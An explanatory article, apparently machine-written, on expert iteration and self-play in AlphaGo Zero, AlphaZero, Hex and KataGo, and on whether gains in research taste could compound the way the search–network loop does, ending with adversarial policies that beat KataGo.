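# Expert iteration and self-play as a model of compounding research efficiency

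## What expert iteration is and what it is said to show about research

Expert iteration is a method for training a computer program to make good decisions. A slow search finds strong decisions, a fast neural network learns to imitate them, and the network then guides the next search, which finds stronger ones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the method in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone and became better at it than any human. Some writers on AI progress think that a machine researcher could improve its choice of experiments in the same way, so that each round of research would make the next one more efficient.

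### Policies, values and search

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In Go, a beginner's policy spreads the probability over much of the board, while a professional's puts nearly all of it on a few points. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which is built around a single neural network that takes in the position of the stones and returns a probability for every move, including passing.

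The same network also returns a value estimate, a prediction of how well things will end from a given situation. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines the value of a situation as the average reward from starting there and following a particular policy. Value depends on the policy because a master may win from a position that a novice would lose. When the play improves, the old estimates therefore go out of date.

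Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In Go, a program can't examine them all. The board has 361 points, so the first three moves can be played in about 47 million ways (361 × 360 × 359), and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves. During training, AlphaGo Zero simulated only 1,600 lines of play before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The policy and value estimate make such a small search useful. The policy narrows it to a few plausible moves, and the value estimate shortens it by letting the program judge a position without playing the game out.

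Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this division of labour between a search function and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and finds it again in Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For decades such programs tried every move at each step, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, instead samples lines of play at random, spends more effort on those that turn out well, and deliberately skips some moves. In Go it worked much better than exhaustive search. The argument about research relies on the same idea, that a searcher with limited resources can gain more from choosing well what to leave out than from being thorough.

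Self-play means generating training games by having a system play against itself. It supplies as many games as the computers can handle, always against an opponent of matching strength, and needs no human records. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games in its first three days of training. Self-play and expert iteration are separate ideas, though people often conflate them because the famous programs used both. Anthony and colleagues define expert iteration for any chain of decisions that ends in a reward, and treat two-player games as an extension. Research has no opponent to play, so the part that might carry over to it is the exchange between search and network.

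The usual measure of progress in games is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A 200-point gap therefore implies winning about three games in four, and a 400-point gap about ten in eleven. The formula closely predicted the result of one of DeepMind's own matches. A longer-trained version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, 4,858. That gap predicts about 87 wins in a hundred games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

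Equal steps in Elo multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, so a straight line on an Elo chart already describes a kind of compounding. Elo ratings are also relative to a pool of players and don't directly measure how far a player is from perfect play, so it is hard to tell from a rising curve how much improvement is still possible.

### Where the method came from

Expert iteration builds on an older idea, policy iteration, for which Silver and colleagues cite a 1960 book by Ronald Howard. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. For example, a courier might have a fixed turn for each crossing in a town. To evaluate this policy, she times the rest of the trip from every crossing. To improve it, she changes her turn at each crossing to head for the neighbouring one that gives the shortest total time. She then times the trips again and repeats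 the process. In a small town with a complete table of times, no round makes her slower.

Go has far too many positions for any such table, so a program has to estimate from samples both how good its policy is and how to improve it. Several groups came close to the modern solution before 2017. Guo and colleagues (2014) trained a network to copy the choices of a tree search in Atari video games, but the search never used the trained network and so stayed the same. The original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined networks with search. But its policy network learned first from the moves of human experts, and the program used search mostly during play and much less during training.

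Anthony, Tian and Barber, at University College London, completed the loop by having the network guide the search that trained it, and they named the method expert iteration. They called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Their inspiration was dual-process theory, which holds that people think in a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, deliberate one. A chess student who studies positions at length develops better intuition, which then helps her choose which lines to study. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons, using a nine-by-nine board. The trained program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with a hand-made theorem prover, when each side had 10,000 search steps per move. It still won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times what the trained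 program used.

AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same loop independently. The London group published the first version of its work after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper came out. The two programs differ in many details and in scale. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero's training used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as their own. After 72 hours of training that started from random play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the gain from each round as small, and the program became strong by repeating the loop. Silver and his co-authors (2018) then extended the method with AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi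 as well as Go.

Two teams developed the loop separately and with very different resources, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one laboratory's hardware. This is weaker evidence about research, because both teams chose board games, where the rules are known exactly and every game ends with a clear winner.

### Experiments, computing power and taste

In one version of the comparison between Go and research, from the blog post *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, hypotheses take the place of positions and experimental runs take the place of moves. A Go program can simulate a move in a fraction of a second, but testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes far more time and compute.

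Experimental compute is the computing power used to run research experiments, as opposed to the thinking that goes into choosing them. It appears to make up most of the computing power that researchers at a leading AI company use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training of models and 90% into experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of models from outside the big commercial laboratories, give similar ratios. These are shares of computing power, not money, and nobody outside the companies has a clear breakdown of what the experiments were.

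A laboratory could in principle have plenty of machine thinkers and still be held back by the pace of its experiments. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, every copy equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for a 900-fold increase in thinking. One of the main conclusions from the interviews was that compute for experiments would likely still be a bottleneck. Five people's opinions about a hypothetical are weak evidence, but the reasoning is clear. Finding better algorithms often takes runs that use a lot of compute, and faster thinking does not make a run finish sooner.

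It may make some runs unnecessary, though. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models plan experiments, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Experimental taste is the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them once somebody else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn measure it by the compute it saves. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI training, to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2 and, by their definition, twice the expert's taste.

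On this definition, doubling a researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for experiments. In theory, then, a company that cannot buy more chips could get around the bottleneck by wasting fewer runs. One way to do this is through prediction, since, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome does not need to run it and can keep the compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. A value estimate similarly saves compute in a Go program by letting the search stop before the end of a game.

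The equivalence has limits. Jaffe and Sherburn ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean finishing in the same time on half the hardware, because a long sequence of experiments allows more rounds of learning from results than a large batch run all at once. Their measure also leaves out the choice of problem, so a researcher could score very well on it while working only on questions not worth answering.

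### Savings that stop, slow down or speed up

The comparison with expert iteration is meant to show that savings in compute compound. A laboratory can use the compute it saves on one question to run experiments on another, and the researcher learns from the results which experiments to run next. A single improvement in taste, however large, saves compute only once. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, says that the quality of present exploration depends on the taste a researcher already has, and that the quality of future exploration also depends on how taste accrues. A program that had excellent taste but learned nothing from its own experiments would not be running anything like AlphaGo Zero's loop.

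Suppose a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips needs 1,000 hours of computing for each useful result, and better research taste cuts this to 500 hours after a year. Three things could happen next.

The savings may reach a ceiling. The number of hours needed might fall to 400, then to 360, and then hardly change, perhaps because somebody has to run a final confirming experiment however good the guess was. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on AI chips. A routine that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, whoever works on it.

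Or the number of hours needed may keep falling, but ever more slowly. It halves again to 250, but this takes two years, and the next halving takes four. Progress slows because each improvement is harder to find than the one before and the extra taste does not quite make up for the difficulty, not because the hours are nearing a minimum.

The savings may also speed up, so that the second halving takes ten months and the third takes eight, because each gain in taste outweighs the added difficulty of the next. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, provided that outside inputs such as computing power and human labour stay fixed. The condition matters because a company that bought more chips every year could show faster and faster progress without any feedback loop. They treat the case in which every halving takes equally long as a knife-edge, since a small change in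 the strength of the feedback would make progress slow down or speed up.

Acceleration may also be temporary. A laboratory might speed up on the parts of research where machines help most, then stall on the parts where they do not, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. At the end of the first year, the three laboratories have identical records, with the time needed for a result down from 1,000 hours to 500. A saving of that size, even if reliably measured, is compatible with all these futures. Distinguishing between them requires evidence on whether one saving makes the next easier to find, and by how much.

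## How search and a learned policy improve each other

In Go, the program starts one turn of the loop by playing a game against itself with its current network. At each position, it runs a search of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play. The network suggests moves to try and evaluates the positions they lead to. A move's visit share is the fraction of simulations that went through it by the end of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 5% and the search sent 40% of its simulations there, the search has found something the network missed. The program stores each position with its visit shares and, once the game is over, the result. It then trains the network to predict the visit shares and the result, and uses the retrained network in the next search.

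Distillation is training a fast model to reproduce what a slower process worked out. The slow process takes most of the hardware. For AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and only 64 to train the networks (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The 64 were of a newer generation, so the ratio somewhat overstates the difference in computing power.

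### The algorithm in steps

Anthony and colleagues define the loop in a general form that doesn't depend on the game or the kind of search. In round i, the apprentice is a policy, π̂ᵢ, and the expert, π*ᵢ, is a search guided by that policy.

1. Choose an initial apprentice, π̂₀, and build the first expert, π*₀, from it.
2. In round i, let the latest apprentice, π̂ᵢ₋₁, play against itself, and take a set of positions from its games.
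3. Run the latest expert, π*ᵢ₋₁, on each of these positions, and store the position together with the expert's recommendation.
4. Train a new apprentice, π̂ᵢ, to predict the stored recommendations.
5. Build a new expert, π*ᵢ, by letting the new apprentice guide the search.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Ordinary imitation learning ends at step 4. A network copies a fixed expert, such as a collection of human games, and is unlikely to become much better than that expert. Step 5 replaces the expert with a stronger one, so the next apprentice has something new to learn.

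Step 4 also matters, because a search works out a move for one position and carries nothing over to the next. After training on a few hundred thousand positions, the network can suggest good moves in positions that no search has examined, provided the game has enough regularity for lessons to transfer.

### How the search spends its simulations

A simulation in AlphaZero begins at the current position and works its way down the tree of moves that earlier simulations have explored. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest score on this formula:

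Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value estimate from the simulations that have played a in s, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gives a before any search. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, and n(s,a) is the number of those that then played a. The designers choose the constant c, which sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

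When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once and returns a value estimate for the position and a prior for each move. The program adds the position to the tree and updates the counts and averages along the path that led there. The next simulation then starts at the root.

The second term is a bonus that is largest for moves with a high prior and no visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, then slowly rises while the search leaves it untried, because N(s) keeps growing. The search therefore follows the prior at first and relies increasingly on the average values.

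A search that looks d moves ahead and considers b candidates at each step must examine b^d lines. The policy reduces b, the breadth of the search, so a program that considers only five candidates at each step examines just 125 lines over three moves. The value estimate reduces d, the depth.

AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, shows how selective such a search can be. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. But evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more computation than applying Stockfish's hand-made formula, and the two programs ran on different hardware, so these figures don't mean that AlphaZero needed 900 times less computation. A count of positions, like a count of experiments, measures efficiency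 only if each one takes about the same resources.

### Why the search usually beats the network

The network evaluates a position in a single pass. The search runs the same network hundreds of times, mostly on positions a few moves ahead, which are often easier to evaluate. A network may fail to detect that a move loses a group of stones four moves later, but it can detect the loss once the stones are nearly surrounded. The search also applies the exact rules of the game, so when a line of play reaches the end, the true result replaces the network's estimate.

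AlphaZero's search also benefits from averaging the network's estimates for all the positions it has looked at below a move. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel. If each estimate were off by about 0.2 and the errors were independent, the average of 65 estimates would be off by about 0.025. A conventional chess search instead assumes the best reply at every step and uses the single value at the end of that line, so if that value is badly wrong, the result is too.

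The network's errors are not really independent, because positions a move or two apart look alike, and a network that misjudges one will probably misjudge its neighbours. Averaging the estimates does not remove a mistake they all share. The search can also stop before it reaches the positions that show whether a move is good. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues claim only that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the raw network. Even so, the difference in Go was very large, with the network playing without search rated more than 2,000 Elo points below the full program.

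### What the network learns from a search

AlphaZero's training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game from the point of view of the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network's value estimate for the position is v, so the first part penalises wrong predictions of the result. In the second part, π(a) is the visit share of move a and p(a) is the probability that the network gives it, with the sum running over all moves. This part is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. Multiplied by a small constant k, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, it discourages extreme parameters and so makes it harder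 for the network to memorise its training games. (The original papers write c for this constant too, although it has nothing to do with the c in the selection formula.)

A network can be trained to predict the share of search visits each move received or, more simply, just the move the search finally chose. Anthony and colleagues tried both and found that training on visit shares produced a player 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57 games in 100 against the other. The advantage is modest, but it requires no extra search because the search already counts the visits.

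Visit shares, the fraction of simulations the search gives each move, provide more information for training than the chosen move alone. Suppose the search splits its simulations 51 to 49 between two moves in one position and 98 to 2 in another. Labels that record only the chosen move don't capture this difference. Visit shares show that a wrong choice hardly matters in the first position, so training can use the network's limited capacity on positions where the choice matters more. They also rank the moves that the search did not choose. This ranking is useful because the next search uses the whole policy as its prior, and a runner-up may turn out to be the best move once the search can look deeper.

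### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations, their visit shares are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The search has changed the top-ranked move from A to B.

If c is 1, average values of 0.10 for A, 0.285 for B and 0.24 for C would lead to roughly this split. At the end of the search, A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/26, B scores 0.285 + 0.3 × 10/66 and C scores 0.24 + 0.1 × 10/11, and each comes to about 0.33. The scores must be nearly equal, because a move with a clearly higher score would have received the next simulation.

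Training now moves the priors towards the visit shares. With the old priors, the policy part of the loss is 1.14 (using natural logarithms). If the network learns the shares exactly, this loss falls to 0.86, the minimum for this target. The next search of the same position starts from the corrected priors, and the table shows its results.

| Move | Old prior | Average value | Visits, first search | Corrected prior | Visits, next search | Visits if B's value is only 0.05 |
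|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.25 | 9 | 15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.285 | 65 | 0.65 | 84 | 30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.10 | 7 | 55 |

With unchanged values, B now receives about 84 of the 100 simulations. It reaches its earlier total of 65 after about 78 simulations, so the search can use most of the other 22 to look further into B. In this small example, expert iteration gains efficiency because the network now does work that the search would otherwise have to repeat.

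B's share has also risen from 65 to 84 without any new evidence in its favour. If the network trained on these new shares, the next search would give B about 94. Repeating the loop can therefore turn a moderate preference into near-certainty, whether or not the preference is right. The average value can correct a wrong preference. If a deeper search found a strong reply to B and showed that its value was really 0.05, C would get more than half of the simulations despite a prior of only 0.10, as in the last column. This correction only works for moves that the search tries.

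A real program improves mostly because training on one position also shifts the priors in similar positions, and the search uses those priors at every position in its tree. It rarely gains from reaching the same position twice.

### The Hex experiments

Anthony and colleagues measured this gain on a nine-by-nine Hex board. They first trained a network to imitate plain Monte Carlo tree search and then used it to guide the search. With equal numbers of iterations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. It ran only about half as fast because each iteration involved a neural network, so a fair comparison would give the plain search twice as many iterations. But with twice the iterations, the plain search won only 56% of games against its original version.

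A 97% win rate is a lead of about 600 Elo points, and a 56% win rate is a lead of about 42. If every doubling of iterations added 42 points, plain search would need about 14 doublings, or more than 10,000 times as many iterations, to catch up. This figure is only illustrative, because it assumes constant returns to search over a huge range. It also leaves out the compute used to train the network, which the program makes up for only if it then plays many games. Even so, the comparison shows why the loop works, since the Hex program gained far more from choosing lines well than from spending the same effort on examining more of them.

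Another experiment compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method that doesn't use search. In REINFORCE, a network plays against itself without looking ahead, and training then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The original AlphaGo had used this method to improve its policy. Starting from the same network, expert iteration produced stronger policies than REINFORCE in less training time, and its policy improved steadily from round to round.

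*Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, the Hex team's blog post about the work, offers an explanation. In ordinary self-play, a move earns credit if it beats one opponent, the network itself, and it may win only because that opponent has a blind spot. A tree search recommends a move only after checking many replies and finding no refutation, so the apprentice in effect learns to play well against many opponents. The amount of information probably matters too, because REINFORCE spreads one result per game across all the moves, whereas search provides a separate training target for each position.

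Matches against MoHex 1.0 gave an outside check on the return to extra search. The trained program won 75.3% of games at equal iterations and still won 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. The tenfold increase therefore gained MoHex about 130 Elo points, or roughly 39 per doubling, close to the 42 that plain search gained from a single doubling. MoHex and the plain search program differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the return to extra search in this game was low over at least a tenfold range.

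None of these matches proves that search and the policy keep improving each other, because a single round of imitation could have produced a strong program. Comparing stages of training gives better evidence. Later apprentices, which choose a move in a single pass through the network, comfortably beat earlier experts, which searched before every move. A network that kept copying the original search could not have surpassed it by so much.

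Anthony and colleagues also compared a version that used only a policy with one that added a value estimate. After equal running time, the version with the value estimate was clearly stronger. Its better expert soon led to a better apprentice.

For comparison with AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. The human games were a fixed set, played mostly by amateurs, while the search that produced the self-taught network's training targets improved as the network did.

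### How AlphaGo Zero's version differs

The Hex system and AlphaGo Zero take their training positions from games played in different ways. In the Hex system, the apprentice plays quickly without searching, and the expert then runs a search on selected positions. In AlphaGo Zero, the search chooses every move, using 1,600 simulations per move for 25,000 games in each iteration. These games take a lot of computation, but the same search picks the move, supplies the visit shares for training and helps decide the result of the game.

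The Hex system's value network estimated the apprentice's chance of winning from a position if it played on without search, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games in which both players searched. A player using search may win from a position that the apprentice would lose without it, so the Hex estimates lag behind the strength of the search that uses them. Silver and colleagues describe the search as both improving the policy, through its visit shares, and evaluating the improved policy, through the games played with it.

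AlphaGo Zero also adds noise at the root, the position from which each search starts. It replaces the network's probability for each move with 75% of that probability plus 25% of a random number. The random numbers for all the moves sum to one, and in Go a small fraction of the moves usually gets most of the total. The worked example shows why a program might need this noise. With c at 1, a move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits has a score of only 0.04 even after 1,600 simulations. If another move has an average value of 0.3, the search never tries the unlikely one, the network never learns about it, and the same happens in the next round. If the noise gives the move a random number of 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05, and the search will try it within the first hundred simulations or so. If the move turns out badly, its low average value soon leads the search back to other moves.

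AlphaGo Zero also picks each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it, so that its games do not all follow the same opening. After that it plays the most visited move.

AlphaGo Zero's new networks also had to pass a test. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. The margin was meant to prevent networks from passing by luck, and one exactly as good as the old network would pass only about 2% of the time. But the test also rejected many small improvements. A network with a true winning rate of 52% would fail about nine times in ten, although training continued in the meantime and a later version could still pass.

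AlphaZero dropped the match that AlphaGo Zero used to test each new network. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Silver and colleagues changed other things at the same time, so this result does not show that the test was useless, but the training loop evidently could run without it. They kept the exploration noise, which was the only search setting they adjusted between chess, shogi and Go, and scaled it to the typical number of legal moves in each.

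### Better and worse experts

If the loop's gains compound, a slightly better search should make a larger difference after many rounds than after one. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a nine-by-nine Hex board by comparing three kinds of search in a training scheme close to AlphaZero's. The first was the usual tree search. The second and weakest, Monte Carlo search, used its simulations to improve only the choice of first move and picked later moves with the network's fixed policy. The third, policy gradient search, kept no tree and instead retrained part of the network during each search.

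Using the same network, tree search played on average about 20 Elo points above policy gradient search, which was about 65 points above Monte Carlo search. Anthony and colleagues then used each method as the expert for a whole training run and compared the resulting networks without any search. The networks ranked in the same order but with wider gaps, which the team attributes to the repeated use of better or worse experts. Although the network trained with policy gradient search ranked second, its program defeated MoHex 2.0, the successor of the 2017 opponent.

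This is direct evidence of compounding inside the loop, but it comes from a single small board and concerns the gap between experts, not the speed of any one run. The same paper also measured how much 800 iterations of tree search added to a network at three stages of the run with policy gradient search. The gain shrank as the network improved, so the network could learn less from the same amount of search. Near the start, at epoch 10 of 450, search added 481 Elo points, enough to win about 94% of games against the bare network. It added 244 points halfway through and 171 at the end, enough to win about 73% of games. At the end of the run with ordinary tree search, it added 123 points.

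## Where the loop levels off in games and formal proofs

In the Hex experiment, search added less and less to the network as training went on. It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo Zero ran into the same limit, partly because its best-known figures come from two different training runs.

### AlphaGo Zero's training curve

The first run lasted about three days. Silver and colleagues report that after 36 hours its player overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. It won the 100–0 match after 72 hours. The second run also started from random play, but it used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. It produced the player rated 5,185, which *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about the result, puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Without search, the same network was rated only 3,055, slightly below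 the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

The idea of a plateau comes from the shape of the published learning curves. Neumann and Gros point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that the curves of both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails, with very little improvement late in training. Silver and colleagues do not claim that AlphaGo Zero reached a plateau. They describe learning in its first run as smooth, and say that self-play has much better "asymptotic performance" than training on human games, which is a claim about where the curves are heading.

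Slow gains late in training don't necessarily mean that a program is near its limit. Suppose a program gains 500 Elo points each time its total training grows tenfold. In a 40-day run on constant hardware, it gains 500 points between day 1 and day 10 and another 300 by day 40, with only 23 of those in the last four days. Plotted against days, the curve looks nearly flat by the end of the run, but the program would gain another 500 points by day 400.

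The tail may also reflect the size of the network. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a larger network and stop long before it stops improving. If the same rule held for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. They leave open whether it does, since those games are much bigger and work differently.

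### Why each round adds less

According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast expert iteration learns depends on how much stronger the search is than the network guiding it, and on how much of that gap the network closes in training. The gap caps what the network can gain in a single round.

Suppose that search adds 400 Elo points to a new network, that training transfers half of that gain to the network, and that search adds 0.8 times as much in each round as in the round before. If training always transfers half, the network gains 200 points in the first round, 160 in the second and 128 in the third. Its total gain never exceeds 200 / (1 − 0.8) = 1,000 points.

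| Round | Network at start | Network with search | Gap | Network's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 520 | 320 | 160 |
| 3 | 360 | 616 | 256 | 128 |
| 10 | 866 | 920 | 54 | 27 |
| Limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The gap shrinks because the search improves less than the network does. In the first round, the network gains 200 points and the search gains 120, or 0.6 of a point for every point the network gains. If the search gained nothing, as when a network imitates a fixed expert, the network would level off at 400. If the search gained a full point for every point, the gap would stay at 400 and the network would gain 200 points every round without limit. If the search gained more than that, the network's gains would grow each round.

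A network that absorbed more of the gap would improve faster but level off at the same point. If it absorbed three quarters, and the search still gained 0.6 of a point for each point the network gained, the first round would add 300 points and shrink the gap from 400 to 280, or 0.7 of its former size. The total gain would again be 300 / (1 − 0.7) = 1,000 points.

Real training is less regular than this formula. In the Hex run with policy gradient search, the gap shrank by about 50% in the first half of training but by only 30% in the second. Three measurements from one run are too few to locate the ceiling, but they do show the gap shrinking, as in the illustration.

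AlphaGo Zero finished with a much larger gap, with the network rated 2,130 points higher with search than without it. Part of this gap arose because the final tournament allowed five seconds per move, compared with 0.4 seconds in training. Even so, the search evidently still found much better moves than the network alone. This suggests that the network could no longer learn much from the search, perhaps because a single pass through a network of that size cannot reproduce the results of thousands of simulations. In that case, a larger network would have continued to improve.

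### A game with a known ceiling

On small Hex boards, unlike in Go, the strength of perfect play is known. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine and compared them with a version of MoHex that can play perfectly on boards of these sizes. In every training run, playing strength followed an S-shaped curve, starting at random play, rising steeply and then reaching a plateau. The best models levelled off at perfect play, and getting there on the nine-by-nine board took a little under three hours on one graphics processor.

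On the steep part of the curve, the best rating for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this slope was the same on every board size. Measured in Elo, progress slowed, because each 500 points took ten times as much compute as the 500 before. But a 500-point lead also multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, so the odds grew slightly faster than the compute. Jones saw no sudden jumps that might mark a key insight.

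In Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones points out that the same result holds in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Each Hex agent might therefore be drawing on a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to its compute. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence. If it isn't, training on Hex steadily added strategies to the pool, with no sign that a larger pool made new ones easier to find.

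Perfect play takes much more compute on larger boards. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed by seven, so at that rate ten more of each would multiply it by about 280 million. A program learning a large game could therefore improve for a very long time before perfect play limited its progress.

Jones also measured how far training can replace search. On the nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. This is the closest parallel in games to a researcher whose better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. The savings are limited because a program must evaluate at least one position before it moves. Jones tested searches of up to 512 positions, and at the measured rate, about 200 times as much training would cut 512 positions to the minimum of one. The extra training also uses compute,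 which offsets some of the savings from reduced search.

### Improving the player and improving the method

All these curves show a player improving while the learning method stays the same. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days using the procedure its designers had chosen before it started. Comparisons between research and expert iteration are mostly about improving the method itself, and in Go people made nearly all of those improvements.

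The researchers' design choices made a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and having one network predict both moves and results added about 600 more. DeepMind automated one small part of the design work by using a statistical optimiser to choose the search settings. The team ran the optimiser again before the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run. The results of one run thus improved the method for the next, but only by adjusting a handful of settings that people had selected for tuning.

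KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, shows how much a better method can reduce the computation needed for training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Both programs learned from self-play with a network and tree search. ELF OpenGo's training took the equivalent of about 74 years on a single graphics processor. KataGo surpassed it after the equivalent of 1.4 years, about 50 times less.

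To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and retrained the program for about two days. The table gives the approximate factor by which training time grew without each technique.

| Technique | What it does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Search of varying length | Runs a long search on a quarter of moves and a short one on the rest | 1.37 |
| Forced trials | Gives unlikely moves a minimum of simulations, then removes the wasted ones from the training targets | 1.25 |
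| Global pooling | Lets every part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65 |
| Go-specific additions | Supplies some standard features of Go positions and shortens the end of the game | 1.55 |

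Varying the search length solves a problem in AlphaZero's design. The value estimate trains on only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, but the policy learns little from a search too short to produce move preferences different from its own. KataGo at first used 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the others, and trained only on the positions with the long search. This averages 225 simulations per move, so the same compute produces more than twice as many games as a constant 600 would. Predicting ownership helps because the final owner of each point shows which parts of the board the program misjudged, which the game's result alone does not.

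The six factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu suspects this is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. Wu attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

A ninefold saving from six techniques does not by itself show compounding, because the savings from six independent discoveries would multiply in the same way. KataGo suggests how one saving could make the next easier to find. Wu's two-day test runs reached roughly professional strength on fewer than 30 graphics processors, and each would have needed many times more computation with ELF's method. More efficient training therefore reduced the compute needed to test further changes to training. The experiments don't show whether it also led to better ideas about what to try.

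### Blind spots behind a high rating

Elo ratings assume that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third. Jones calls this the central limitation of the system. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to amateurs.

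The attacking program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to predict. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it without a computer's help, and it also works against other superhuman Go programs. More search helps KataGo only partly, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. No single rating can describe the attacker's strength, because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

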